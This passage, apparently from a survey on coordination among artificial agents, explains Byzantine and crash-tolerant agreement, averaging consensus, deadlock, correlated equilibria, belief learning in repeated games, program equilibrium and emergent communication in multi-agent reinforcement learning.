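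Lamport and colleagues also show that reaching rough agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, is no easier than reaching exact agreement. Signatures make agreement easier because, if nobody can forge or alter a signed order, lieutenant 2 cannot misquote the commander. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

### Agreement takes extra rounds

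Agreement is slow even when agents crash but never lie. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the theorem that a protocol tolerating B crashes among at least B + 2 agents must sometimes take B + 1 rounds of messages. The bound goes back to Fischer and Lynch's *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* (1982).

In a simple agreement protocol, agents need more rounds of messages if more of them may crash. Suppose three agents hold 0, 1 and 1, and agree to adopt the lowest value they have heard. Agent 1 crashes while sending its 0, after reaching agent 2 but not agent 3. If the survivors decide after one round, agent 2 picks 0 and agent 3 picks 1. A second round lets agent 2 pass the 0 to agent 3. In a larger group where two agents may crash, agent 2 could crash halfway through the second round, so the group needs a third round. A Byzantine agent can defeat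 this rule however many rounds the agents run, because it can withhold a value until the last round and then send it to only some of the others (Aspnes, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, 2020).

Agreement can take longer when agents might crash, even if none does. If f agents actually crash, a protocol that tolerates B crashes may need the smaller of f + 2 and B + 1 rounds, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2024). With no crashes, that is two rounds, whereas agents certain of one another's reliability would need only one. Randomness makes agreement much faster on average, though some unlucky runs still take B + 1 rounds.

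### When nobody can tell a slow agent from a dead one

Working in rounds requires a known limit on how long a message can take, so that an agent can stop waiting and conclude that nothing is coming. An asynchronous system has no such limit. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that in such a system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one agent might crash. Their proof assumes that agents have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash, but it holds even when every message eventually arrives intact, no agent lies, and only one agent has to decide.

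The proof considers situations that are still open, meaning the outcome could be either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive. It has two steps.

At least one starting situation is open, meaning that either outcome is still possible. Changing one agent's value at a time gives a series of starting situations that runs from every agent holding 0 to every agent holding 1. The outcome is 0 at the first and 1 at the last. If none of them were open, two neighbouring situations that differ in only one agent's value would have to lead to different outcomes. But that agent might crash before sending anything, and the others, unable to tell the two situations apart, would then have to reach the same decision in both.

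An open situation can also stay open. Fischer and colleagues show that the network can deliver any message waiting for an agent P, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the outcome open. If it could not, there would be two situations one step apart, and delivering the message would fix the outcome at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. If another agent took that step, it would not matter whether the step came before or after the delivery to P, so the same situation would lead to both outcomes, which is impossible. If P took the step, P could then fall silent. The others would have to decide without P, since it may have crashed, and they could not see which steps it took before falling silent. They would therefore make the same decision in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them.

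The network can keep the agents undecided for ever by repeating the second step for each message in turn, even though every message arrives and no agent crashes. Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements, rather than concluding that consensus is unachievable in practice. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* sorts the solutions of the next two decades into four groups, according to whether they rely on randomness, timing, ways of detecting failures, or stronger tools for synchronising.

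An agent using a timeout waits for a while and then carries on as if a silent agent had crashed. On a slow network, that guess may be wrong. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, agents never decide wrongly, however late the messages are (safety), and they reach a decision once delays have stayed within some limit for long enough (liveness). An agent proposes a value and decides on it only after enough others have accepted it to rule out any rival.

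This caution requires more agents. A group that has to survive B crashes cannot wait for more than N − B replies. If N were 2B, a slow network could separate the group into two halves, and each could take the other for dead and decide alone. With 2B + 1 agents, any two sets of N − B have a member in common. If agents can lie, the overlap must include an honest one, which takes 3B + 1. Signatures don't lower that number, because a liar can sign two contradictory statements. These are the group sizes needed to tolerate B faults:

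| Fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any size | 2B + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any size | 3B + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3B + 1 | 3B + 1 | impossible |

The last column applies to deterministic protocols. Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983) avoids its limits by using randomness. In protocols of this kind, agents vote repeatedly, and an agent that sees no clear majority tosses a coin to choose its next vote. As long as a majority of agents keep running, they decide with probability 1, even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the order in which messages arrive. An endless run is possible but has probability zero. Reaching a decision can still take many rounds, since ten agents tossing separate coins all get the same result only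 once in 512 rounds on average.

### Agreement by averaging

Robots that need a common speed or heading can often do without exact agreement. In a widely used method, which control engineers also call consensus, each agent repeatedly moves part of the way towards its neighbours:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε · Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's value at step t, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. Take three agents in a line holding 0, 3 and 9, with ε = 1/3. The first moves a third of the way to the second and reaches 1. The second feels a pull of −3 from one side and +6 from the other, and moves to 4. The third falls to 7. The middle column of the table follows them further:

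| Step | All three follow the rule | Third agent stuck at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 3, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 4, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4.67, 9 |
| 3 | 2.67, 4, 5.33 | 2.89, 5.22, 9 |
| 20 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 | 8.40, 8.63, 9 |

Whatever one agent gains from a neighbour, the neighbour loses, so the total stays at 12 and the values approach their average, 4. After step 1, each step shrinks the remaining gaps by a third. A larger step size does not always speed up agreement. With ε = 1, the same agents' values go to (3, 6, 3), then (6, 0, 6), then (0, 12, 0), and the swings keep growing.

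The right-hand column shows how a single faulty agent can pull the others to its own value just by repeating it. Suppose the third agent has a jammed sensor and always reports 9. The other two stop changing only when their values match their neighbours', so they drift all the way to 9.

Agents can limit the damage by discarding extreme values before they average. Suppose four agents all hear each other. Three work properly and hold 0, 3 and 5, and the fourth is faulty and stuck at 9. Each working agent drops the highest and lowest of the four values and averages the other two, which gives 4, so all three agree at once and stay there. The faulty agent still has some influence, because the working agents' own average was 2.67, but it can never push them outside the range from 0 to 5. Even if it sends different numbers to different agents, the gap between the highest and lowest working agents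 at least halves at every step.

Trimming works only if each agent has enough neighbours. In the line of three, the first agent has only its own value and one neighbour's, so dropping the highest and lowest would leave it with nothing. Three agents are too few even if they all hear each other. A liar can report −100 to an agent at 0 and 100 to an agent at 3. Each of them then drops the highest and lowest values and keeps its own, so the two never agree. As in the Byzantine bound, tolerating one liar takes at least four agents.

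### Dining philosophers and deadlock

Agents can also get stuck in deadlock, where each is waiting for something that another one holds. In Edsger Dijkstra's example, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose that each picks up the left fork, waits for the right one, and puts nothing down before eating. If all five pick up their left forks at once, each waits for ever for a neighbour to finish. Lamport thought the puzzle got more attention than it deserved, but its popularity gave him the idea of presenting the Byzantine problem as a story.

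Numbering the forks 1 to 5 round the table prevents the deadlock if every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four of them still start on the same side, but the one between forks 5 and 1 starts on the other. The philosophers can't all get stuck, because whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use either has both forks already or is waiting for one with a higher number, which must be free. That philosopher can eat and then put both forks down. The argument applies to any number of agents and resources, as long as all the agents follow the same order.

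The philosophers need some such difference between them. Suppose all five follow the same deterministic rules, start in the same state, and move at the same moments. Their states will stay identical after every step, so if one eats, all five must eat, and there aren't enough forks for that. Putting the forks back and trying again doesn't help, because they all do so together. Having one philosopher start with the right fork breaks the symmetry, and so do random choices. *Another Advantage of Free Choice* cites work by Lehmann and Rabin, who used randomness to let identical philosophers share the forks.

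### Locks and optimistic concurrency control

The forks stand for anything that only one agent can safely use at a time, such as a file or an account. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of 100, and each wants to spend 30. Both read 100, subtract 30 and write back 70, so the record shows 30 spent when they have spent 60.

A lock prevents this. An agent acquires the lock before it reads the budget and releases it after writing, and other agents wait until it does. The second agent then reads 70 and writes 40. Agents that need several locks at once can deadlock like the philosophers, and acquiring the locks in a fixed order prevents this, as it does for them.

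Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts at the end. For example, a shared budget carries a version number that goes up with every change. Two agents both read "100, version 1". The first writes 70 on condition that the version is still 1, and the version becomes 2. The second agent's write has the same condition, so it fails, and the agent reads the budget again and starts over. The check and the write have to happen as a single step, or another change could occur between them.

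Whether locking or retrying is better depends on how often agents collide and how much work they lose each time. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, an agent needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to succeed. That is about 1.1 when p is 0.1, but 10 when p is 0.9, and locking would then waste far less effort. Coding agents that edit the same files face the same choice.

Locks also bring back the problem of telling slow agents from crashed ones. If an agent crashes while holding a lock, any other agent that needs it waits forever, so many systems make locks expire. But an agent that was only slow may resume after its lock has expired and overwrite another agent's work. Checking the version at the moment of writing prevents this, so designers often combine locks with version checks.

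### A traffic light as a shared random signal

Two cars reach a crossroads at the same time, from different directions. Each can go or wait. Going alone is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash costs each driver 9:

| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| **First car waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomness, one car always goes and the other always waits, which is efficient but unfair. As with the philosophers, nothing in the drivers' situation determines who should go first. If they randomise separately, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/10. They then both wait 81% of the time and crash 1% of the time, and each driver's average payoff is 0.

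A traffic light that favours each road half the time raises the average to 1/2 each and prevents crashes. It also gives both drivers a reason to obey. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so going would bring −9 instead of 0. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so waiting would give up 1. This makes the light a correlated equilibrium. In general, suppose a signal picks the joint action a with probability p(a) and tells each agent its own part. The signal is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every instruction aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

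Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, uᵢ is agent i's payoff, and the sum runs over everything the others might do. At the crossroads, the left-hand side is ½ · 9 = 4.5 for a driver who sees red and ½ · 1 = 0.5 for one who sees green.

The drivers can coordinate without messages because they learned what the colours mean before they met. Halpern and Moses use the red light as an example of common knowledge that people have by belonging to a community, here licensed drivers. The signal must also be reliable. If a fault sometimes shows green to both roads, a driver who sees green and expects others to obey the light should go only if the chance that the other driver also sees green is below 1 in 10.

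## What has been proved about predicting other agents

Agents with no traffic light to follow and no way to talk can still watch what others do and plan around it. Prediction in this sense has two parts. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability b(π) to each policy π that the other agent might be following. It then makes a best response, meaning the action a that maximises its expected payoff,

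Σ b(π) · u(a, π)

where u(a, π) is its average payoff from a when the other agent follows π. On the unmarked road, the belief was simply p, the probability that the other car keeps left. Agents that meet repeatedly can improve such estimates with experience, but the estimates do not always become accurate.

### Fictitious play

The simplest way to form a belief about what another agent will do is to count its past actions. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, an agent assumes that the other's next action will follow the frequencies of its past actions, and chooses a best response to those frequencies. Because there are no past actions to count in the first round, the agent gives each action a starting weight. If the weights are w for left and v for right, and the other agent has gone left n times in t rounds, the estimated probability of left is (w + n)/(w + v + t).

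When both agents learn this way, the frequencies of their actions approach a Nash equilibrium in several kinds of game, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any player gains or loses by changing its action. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) credits the result for potential games to Monderer and Shapley. A shared payoff is such a function, so the result covers every common-interest game, but it does not establish how quickly the agents approach equilibrium. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-agent common-interest games in which the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of actions.

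Even when the frequencies settle quickly, the agents may not be coordinating. Suppose two identical robots meet head-on in a corridor every morning. Call the sides left and right as they appear on a floor plan, so that the words mean the same for both robots. They pass if they choose different sides, which earns 1, and block each other if they choose the same side, which earns 0. Both start with a weight of 1.5 for left and 1 for right:

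| Round | Estimated probability that the other goes left | Both robots go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | right | blocked |
| 2 | 0.43 | left | blocked |
| 3 | 0.56 | right | blocked |
| 4 | 0.45 | left | blocked |
| 101 | 0.502 | right | blocked |

Each robot predicts that the other will go left, steps right, and finds the other there too. Each then revises its estimate just enough to predict right next time, so both step left and block each other again. The estimates do converge on 1/2, and going left half the time is an equilibrium of this game. But two robots tossing separate coins would pass each other on half of all mornings, while these two never pass because they always switch sides together. The convergence theorem covers how often each robot goes left, but not how often the two choose different sides.

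One random slip is enough to end the pattern. If robot A goes left by accident in round 3, the robots pass each other. B then puts the probability of A going left at 0.64 and stays on the right, while A puts the probability of B going left at 0.45 and stays on the left. Every further pass reinforces both estimates, so they never block each other again. A small initial difference between the robots also prevents the pattern. If B starts with a weight of 2.5 for left instead of 1.5, both still step right in round 1, but only A then switches to the left, and they pass from round 2 onwards.

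*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) analyses a version of this game in which the agents start with equal weights and toss a coin whenever both sides look equally good. They get a new chance to coordinate at every second meeting, so the probability that they still haven't coordinated after ten rounds is 1/32. Boutilier also simulated agents whose actions sometimes fail and who see only where the other ended up. The more reliable their actions were, the longer they took to coordinate, because failed actions led the agents to try alternatives by accident.

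Designers can build the randomness into the agents. In smooth fictitious play, an agent usually picks the action that looks better but sometimes picks the other, more often when the two look nearly equal. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games* (2019) proves that, in almost all potential games with two actions per player, this leads with probability 1 to play close to an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. In the corridor, those equilibria are the two ways the agents can pass each other.

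### A prior with a grain of truth

The corridor robots cannot detect that they are alternating, though an onlooker would notice within a week. This is because of an assumption built into their counting method, fictitious play. *Belief Learning*, a survey by the economist John Nachbar, explains that fictitious play is equivalent to Bayesian learning by an agent that is certain the other agent draws its action with the same unknown probability every time.

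A Bayesian learner can consider other policies too. It starts with a prior probability for each policy. After every round, it multiplies that probability by the chance that the policy would have produced what the other agent just did, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a robot assigns 99% probability to the other agent choosing left or right by tossing a fair coin, and 1% to it going right in odd rounds and left in even ones. Each round that fits the alternating pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. After ten such rounds the probability of alternation is 91%, and after fourteen it is above 99%.

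Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that agents in a repeated game eventually predict one another accurately if each agent's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually using. Their behaviour also approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result applies to agents that know their own payoffs, see every action and maximise their expected payoff over an endless series of rounds, in which later rounds may count for less. Game theorists call the condition on the priors a grain of truth. A slightly weaker condition is enough, which is that no agent gives probability zero to anything that has a positive chance of happening.

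Accurate prediction does not guarantee a good outcome. If two robots meeting in a corridor each toss a coin to choose a side, and each expects the other to do so, their predictions are correct but they still block each other half the time. The agents also learn only about what happens. *Belief Learning* points out that an agent may therefore stay wrong forever about how its partner would respond to an action it never tries.

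The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the designers of the corridor robots add the alternating pattern to both priors. The robots detect the pattern at the same moment, both predict that the other will go right, and both go left, so the alternation stops as soon as they predict it. To meet the condition, each prior would have to include the other robot's whole learning method, which depends on that robot's own prior.

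### Why optimising agents are hard to predict

Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this difficulty is general. One of his examples can be adapted to the corridor. Each robot is certain that the other follows one of three policies: always left (probability 0.4), always right (0.2) or a fair coin (0.4). It could soon learn to predict any of them. The total probability of left is 0.6, so both robots step right. That rules out "always left" and raises the probability of right to 0.75, so both step left. Each has now seen the other go both ways and is certain that the other is tossing a coin. Left and right then look equally good, and if both robots happen to keep choosing left, they block each other forever without either changing its belief.

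The mistake is that neither robot's prior included the policy that both are following, which is to watch the other and then switch. Nachbar's later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), states the general conflict in terms of the set of policies that each agent considers. Ideally, these sets would meet three conditions:

- **Learnability:** if both agents use policies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
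- **Diversity:** if a set contains a policy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same policy with left and right exchanged, and the two agents' sets are equally rich.
- **Consistency:** each agent's own set contains a best response to its belief.

For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions. In these games, if one agent follows a policy that always names a definite action, the other agent can use a simple variation of that policy to hold the first to a poor payoff in every round. Diversity puts that variation in the other agent's set, and learnability means that the first agent would come to predict it. But an agent that predicted it would change its own behaviour, so the original policy was not a best response. Considering more complicated policies does not help. If both agents consider every policy that depends on the last k rounds, a best response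 has to remember more than k rounds.

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement. In a coordination game, an agent that spoils every meeting also hurts itself, so an optimising agent would not do this. Norman therefore requires agents to predict only the behaviour that optimising produces. Under that requirement, the conflict disappears for many coordination games. For example, two agents can learn to coordinate if both know a sufficiently high limit on how many past rounds the other's policy uses, and start with a uniform prior over all policies within that limit. They settle for policies that are very nearly optimal. The conflict remains in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Even there, Nachbar's theorem rules out only beliefs that meet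 certain conditions, not every way of learning.

Another response is to build a set of policies large enough to contain its own best responses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. Its answers can be random, and Nachbar's argument fails because a policy in the set need not have a non-random counterpart there. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same kind of set to construct Bayesian players that meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The construction is only limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled. This proves that such a set exists but does not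 give robots a practical method.

Foster and Young found a limit on prediction that holds whatever the agents' priors are and however they learn. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), two players repeatedly play matching pennies, but the value of each prize to a player differs slightly from 1 by an amount the other player does not know. Suppose player A gets 1.03 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch. If p is A's estimate of the probability that B plays heads, A's expected payoff is 1.03p − (1 − p) from heads and (1 − p) − p from tails. These are equal only when p = 2/4.03, or about 0.496. Above that value A must play heads, and below it tails.

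For players who care only about the current round, the argument then takes three steps:

1. If A is going to play a definite side, a B that predicts well will foresee it and choose a definite side too. One of them is then on the losing side and would have switched if it had predicted correctly. So for both to predict well, both must be randomising.
2. An agent that optimises exactly will randomise only if its two options are exactly equal in value, which for A means an estimate of exactly 2/4.03.
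3. A's estimate comes from a finite record of past moves, so only finitely many estimates are possible in any round. The prize values come from a continuous range, and the probability that they fit one of those estimates exactly is zero.

Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Bad predictions occur in a positive fraction of rounds, although the long-run frequencies of play may still look like an equilibrium to an outsider.

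The result depends on the agents optimising exactly, and agents that randomise between two nearly equal options can avoid it. It also depends on a game in which being predictable is a disadvantage, such as matching pennies, where a player whose next move is obvious loses. Predictability helps when two robots meet in a corridor, because if one always keeps left, the other can get past.

### "I think that you think"

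The agents described so far learn from repeated meetings. An agent meeting a partner for the first time can instead try to work out what the partner will do. If the partner is doing the same, as the British and French drivers were, each prediction depends on another, without end.

Level-k reasoning cuts this regress off after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule, a level-1 agent makes a best response to level 0, and each higher level makes a best response to the level below it. If a level-0 robot goes left in the corridor, level 1 goes right, level 2 left and level 3 right. A level-2 robot gets past a level-3 robot but blocks a level-2 or level-4 robot. Two robots get past each other only if their levels differ by an odd number, and neither knows the other's level, so thinking further ahead does not make a robot better at this game.

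In a related approach, the cognitive hierarchy, each agent responds to a mixture of the lower levels of reasoning. This hedges against misjudging how deeply the partner reasons, but two identical robots would still make the same choice unless they randomised.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended nested beliefs to tasks with many steps and hidden facts. Their model is the interactive POMDP. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, it takes the viewpoint of one agent, and the others may have different goals. Instead of a probability for each state s alone, agent i keeps probabilities over triples,

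(s, bⱼ, θⱼ)

where bⱼ is what agent j might believe and θⱼ covers everything else about j that affects its behaviour, such as its goal. But bⱼ is itself a belief about the world and about agent i, so the definition never reaches the bottom. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define finitely nested versions as computable approximations. At level ℓ, agent i considers only partners whose own beliefs stop at level ℓ − 1.

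Even finite nesting takes a lot of computation. To predict j, agent i has to solve j's planning problem for each belief that j might hold, and those problems contain predictions about i. If an agent considers ten models of its partner at every level, three levels can require a thousand plans at the bottom. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) notes that working out what j believes requires planning, and that planning requires working out how i's own actions will change j's beliefs.

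Researchers have used approximations to reduce the computation needed. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaces the full set of nested beliefs with samples. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent acts as if it could see the whole state. The time needed to predict that agent then grows only in proportion to the number of steps and the depth of reasoning, and the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The resulting plan has a performance guarantee, which weakens as the predictions get worse. The method is therefore most useful for agents with good sensors, for which the assumption is nearly true.

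Truncating the regress also introduces an error that more computing power does not remove. A level-ℓ agent always assumes that its partner reasons less deeply than it does. Two level-3 agents each model the other as level 2, and both are wrong. If both move up to level 4, each models the other as level 3, which is still one level too low.

### Agents that read each other's programs

An agent that can read its partner's program doesn't have to guess how deeply it reasons. Game theorists usually study this in the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

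| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit this idea to Howard in 1988 and its further formal treatment to Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. A weakness is that an extra space in one of the files would make both programs defect.

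A less brittle program would run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's action. But when two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever produces an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by giving the program a small probability ε of cooperating without running its opponent, which stops the loop. Otherwise, the program runs its opponent and copies the result.

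Suppose ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet. Each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain takes 20 runs on average, and the probability of needing more than 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chain ends with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates, and each run copies the one it called, until the original program cooperates too. Both players therefore get 3 every time. If the opponent always defects, the program cooperates only 5% of the time, and the opponent averages 0.05 · 5 + 0.95 · 1 = 1.2. An opponent that cooperates only some of the time also averages less than 3.

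Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each level of simulation takes the place of an earlier round. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the program also cooperates with a different program, one that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none.

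The method has a problem with more than two players because the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, which gives an average of about 600 simulations at the tenth level.

Simulating a partner doesn't always break a tie, either. Suppose each corridor robot goes left with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates the other and takes the opposite side. Every extra level of simulation reverses the answer, so a robot's choice depends on whether its chain of simulations has an odd or even number of levels. The two robots' chains are independent, and the robots block each other almost exactly half the time, as they would if each tossed a coin.

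All these programs require unusual openness, because each agent must be able to read the other's complete source code and know that this code will make the decision. To simulate the other agent, it also needs enough computing power to run the code and access to any private information the code uses. For example, if a robot's choice depends on what its camera sees, a partner that has the robot's entire program but not the camera image may still be unable to predict that choice.

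## Experiments with agents that learn to communicate or follow a shared signal

The proofs about announcements and traffic lights mostly assume that agents already know what a message means or what to do at a red light. Agents that learn by trial and error can start without such a code or rule, and researchers have trained them in simulated tasks to see whether they can develop their own.

### Learning beside other learners

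In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

A lone learner can usually count on its actions having much the same effects over time, but when several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing. A crate robot might learn that going left never helps, when the real reason is that its partner always goes right. Once the partner starts going left, the lesson is wrong. For this reason, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had to stop retraining agents on stored records of past experience, a standard technique that is often used with lone learners. Those records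 go out of date as the other agents change.

Many experiments reduce the problem through centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents share information freely while they learn, usually in a simulator, but afterwards have only their own observations and any messages the task allows. Some designers train a critic, a network that uses information about the whole situation to estimate how well the team is doing, and discard it after training. Others use parameter sharing, in which all the agents run copies of one network and behave differently only because they receive different inputs.

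### How agents learned a code

Foerster and colleagues compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is just another action. An agent estimates how much reward each possible message will lead to, usually sends the one with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates afterwards. This is difficult because even a useful message brings no reward until the other agent understands it.

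Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem. Agent 1 sees a bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees a bit s₂ and the message, and chooses an action a. The reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a)

which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, so agent 2 needs to know s₁. Until agent 2 uses the messages, every message earns 0 on average whatever s₁ is, and agent 1 has no reason to prefer one to another.

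Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more information about how to improve its messages. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number inside the network would change its error. During training, a DIAL message is a real number that passes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The gradient of the receiver's error can then pass back through the message to the sender, indicating whether to raise or lower that number. In the small problem, these corrections depend on what agent 2 saw and did, so they do not cancel out as the rewards do.

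After training, DIAL rounds each message to a single bit. It prepares for this by adding random noise to the messages during training, which pushes the sender towards values far enough apart to remain distinct after rounding. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential.

They tested both methods on a riddle. Several prisoners live in separate cells, and each day a warden takes one at random to a room with a light switch, which is their only means of communication. The prisoner can set the switch and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. A correct announcement earns the team 1, a false one earns −1, and no announcement before the deadline earns 0. With four prisoners and a ten-day limit, each prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies.

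With three prisoners and six days, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 games, whether or not the agents shared parameters. DIAL with shared parameters was much faster than RIAL. In the policy it found, a prisoner who enters after the second day needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have already been there, because a third would have ended the game. The switch has two positions, one for each case. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

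In a harder test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to identify the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn.

In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) kept messages real-valued even after training. In their system, CommNet, each agent receives an average of the other agents' internal signals before it acts. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity. With reinforcement learning, the agents pulled 94% of the levers when they could communicate and 59% when they could not. Choosing at random would cover 67% of the levers on average, so the agents that could not communicate did worse than chance.

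CommNet also drove simulated cars through a crossroads, where each car could see only the squares next to it. With the simplest type of network, it cut the share of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2%. On a map with four connected junctions, the share fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs.

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two later methods. One trains agents to send messages close to natural language, so that people can interpret them. In the other, called "tacit" communication, agents first learn to cooperate with explicit messages and end up relying on implicit signals alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats invented codes as usually undesirable for agents built on language models, because people want to read what the agents send. Such agents also start with a common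 language, so they come closer to meeting Farrell and Rabin's assumption about shared meanings.

### Whether the messages matter

If a team earns more reward when designers add a communication channel, its agents are probably using the channel. Researchers have also looked for communication by checking whether an agent's messages match what it sees or does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that this check can mislead. They distinguish positive signalling, where a speaker's messages are statistically related to its observations or actions, from positive listening, where the messages change the listener's behaviour.

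In their experiment, two agents saw a new payoff table in every round, exchanged messages and then chose actions. The agents' interests partly conflicted. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, or how much a message reveals about the speaker's own next action, with 0 meaning nothing at all. The agents appeared to be announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that no message could influence anyone:

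| Training set-up | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents' messages matched their actions just as well when nobody received them. This match, called speaker consistency, arose because the network used the same inner layers to choose the action and the message. Those layers learned to sort situations by which action was best, so the messages also varied with the best action. Speaker consistency appeared even when the researchers did not train the part of the network that produced messages, and it nearly vanished when messages and actions came from separate networks.

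The messages were of little use to the listeners, who could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues held the situation fixed, swapped one message for another, and recorded whether the listener's action probabilities changed. They hardly changed in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Lowe and colleagues recommend this test over removing the messages after training, which may hurt a network's performance just because the missing input is unfamiliar, even if the messages never contained any information.

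The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also warns that informative messages do not prove communication, since the receiver may be ignoring them. Another survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), defines positive listening more loosely and includes agents that process a message and then reject it. A test that swaps messages and checks whether the receiver's action changes could miss that kind of listening.

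Listening to a signal does not guarantee that agents agree on its meaning either. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), a sender and a receiver in separate environments play a signalling game. They always get the same reward, but the sender never finds out what the receiver did. Such agents can learn to coordinate without the receiver understanding the sender.

### Training agents to speak and listen

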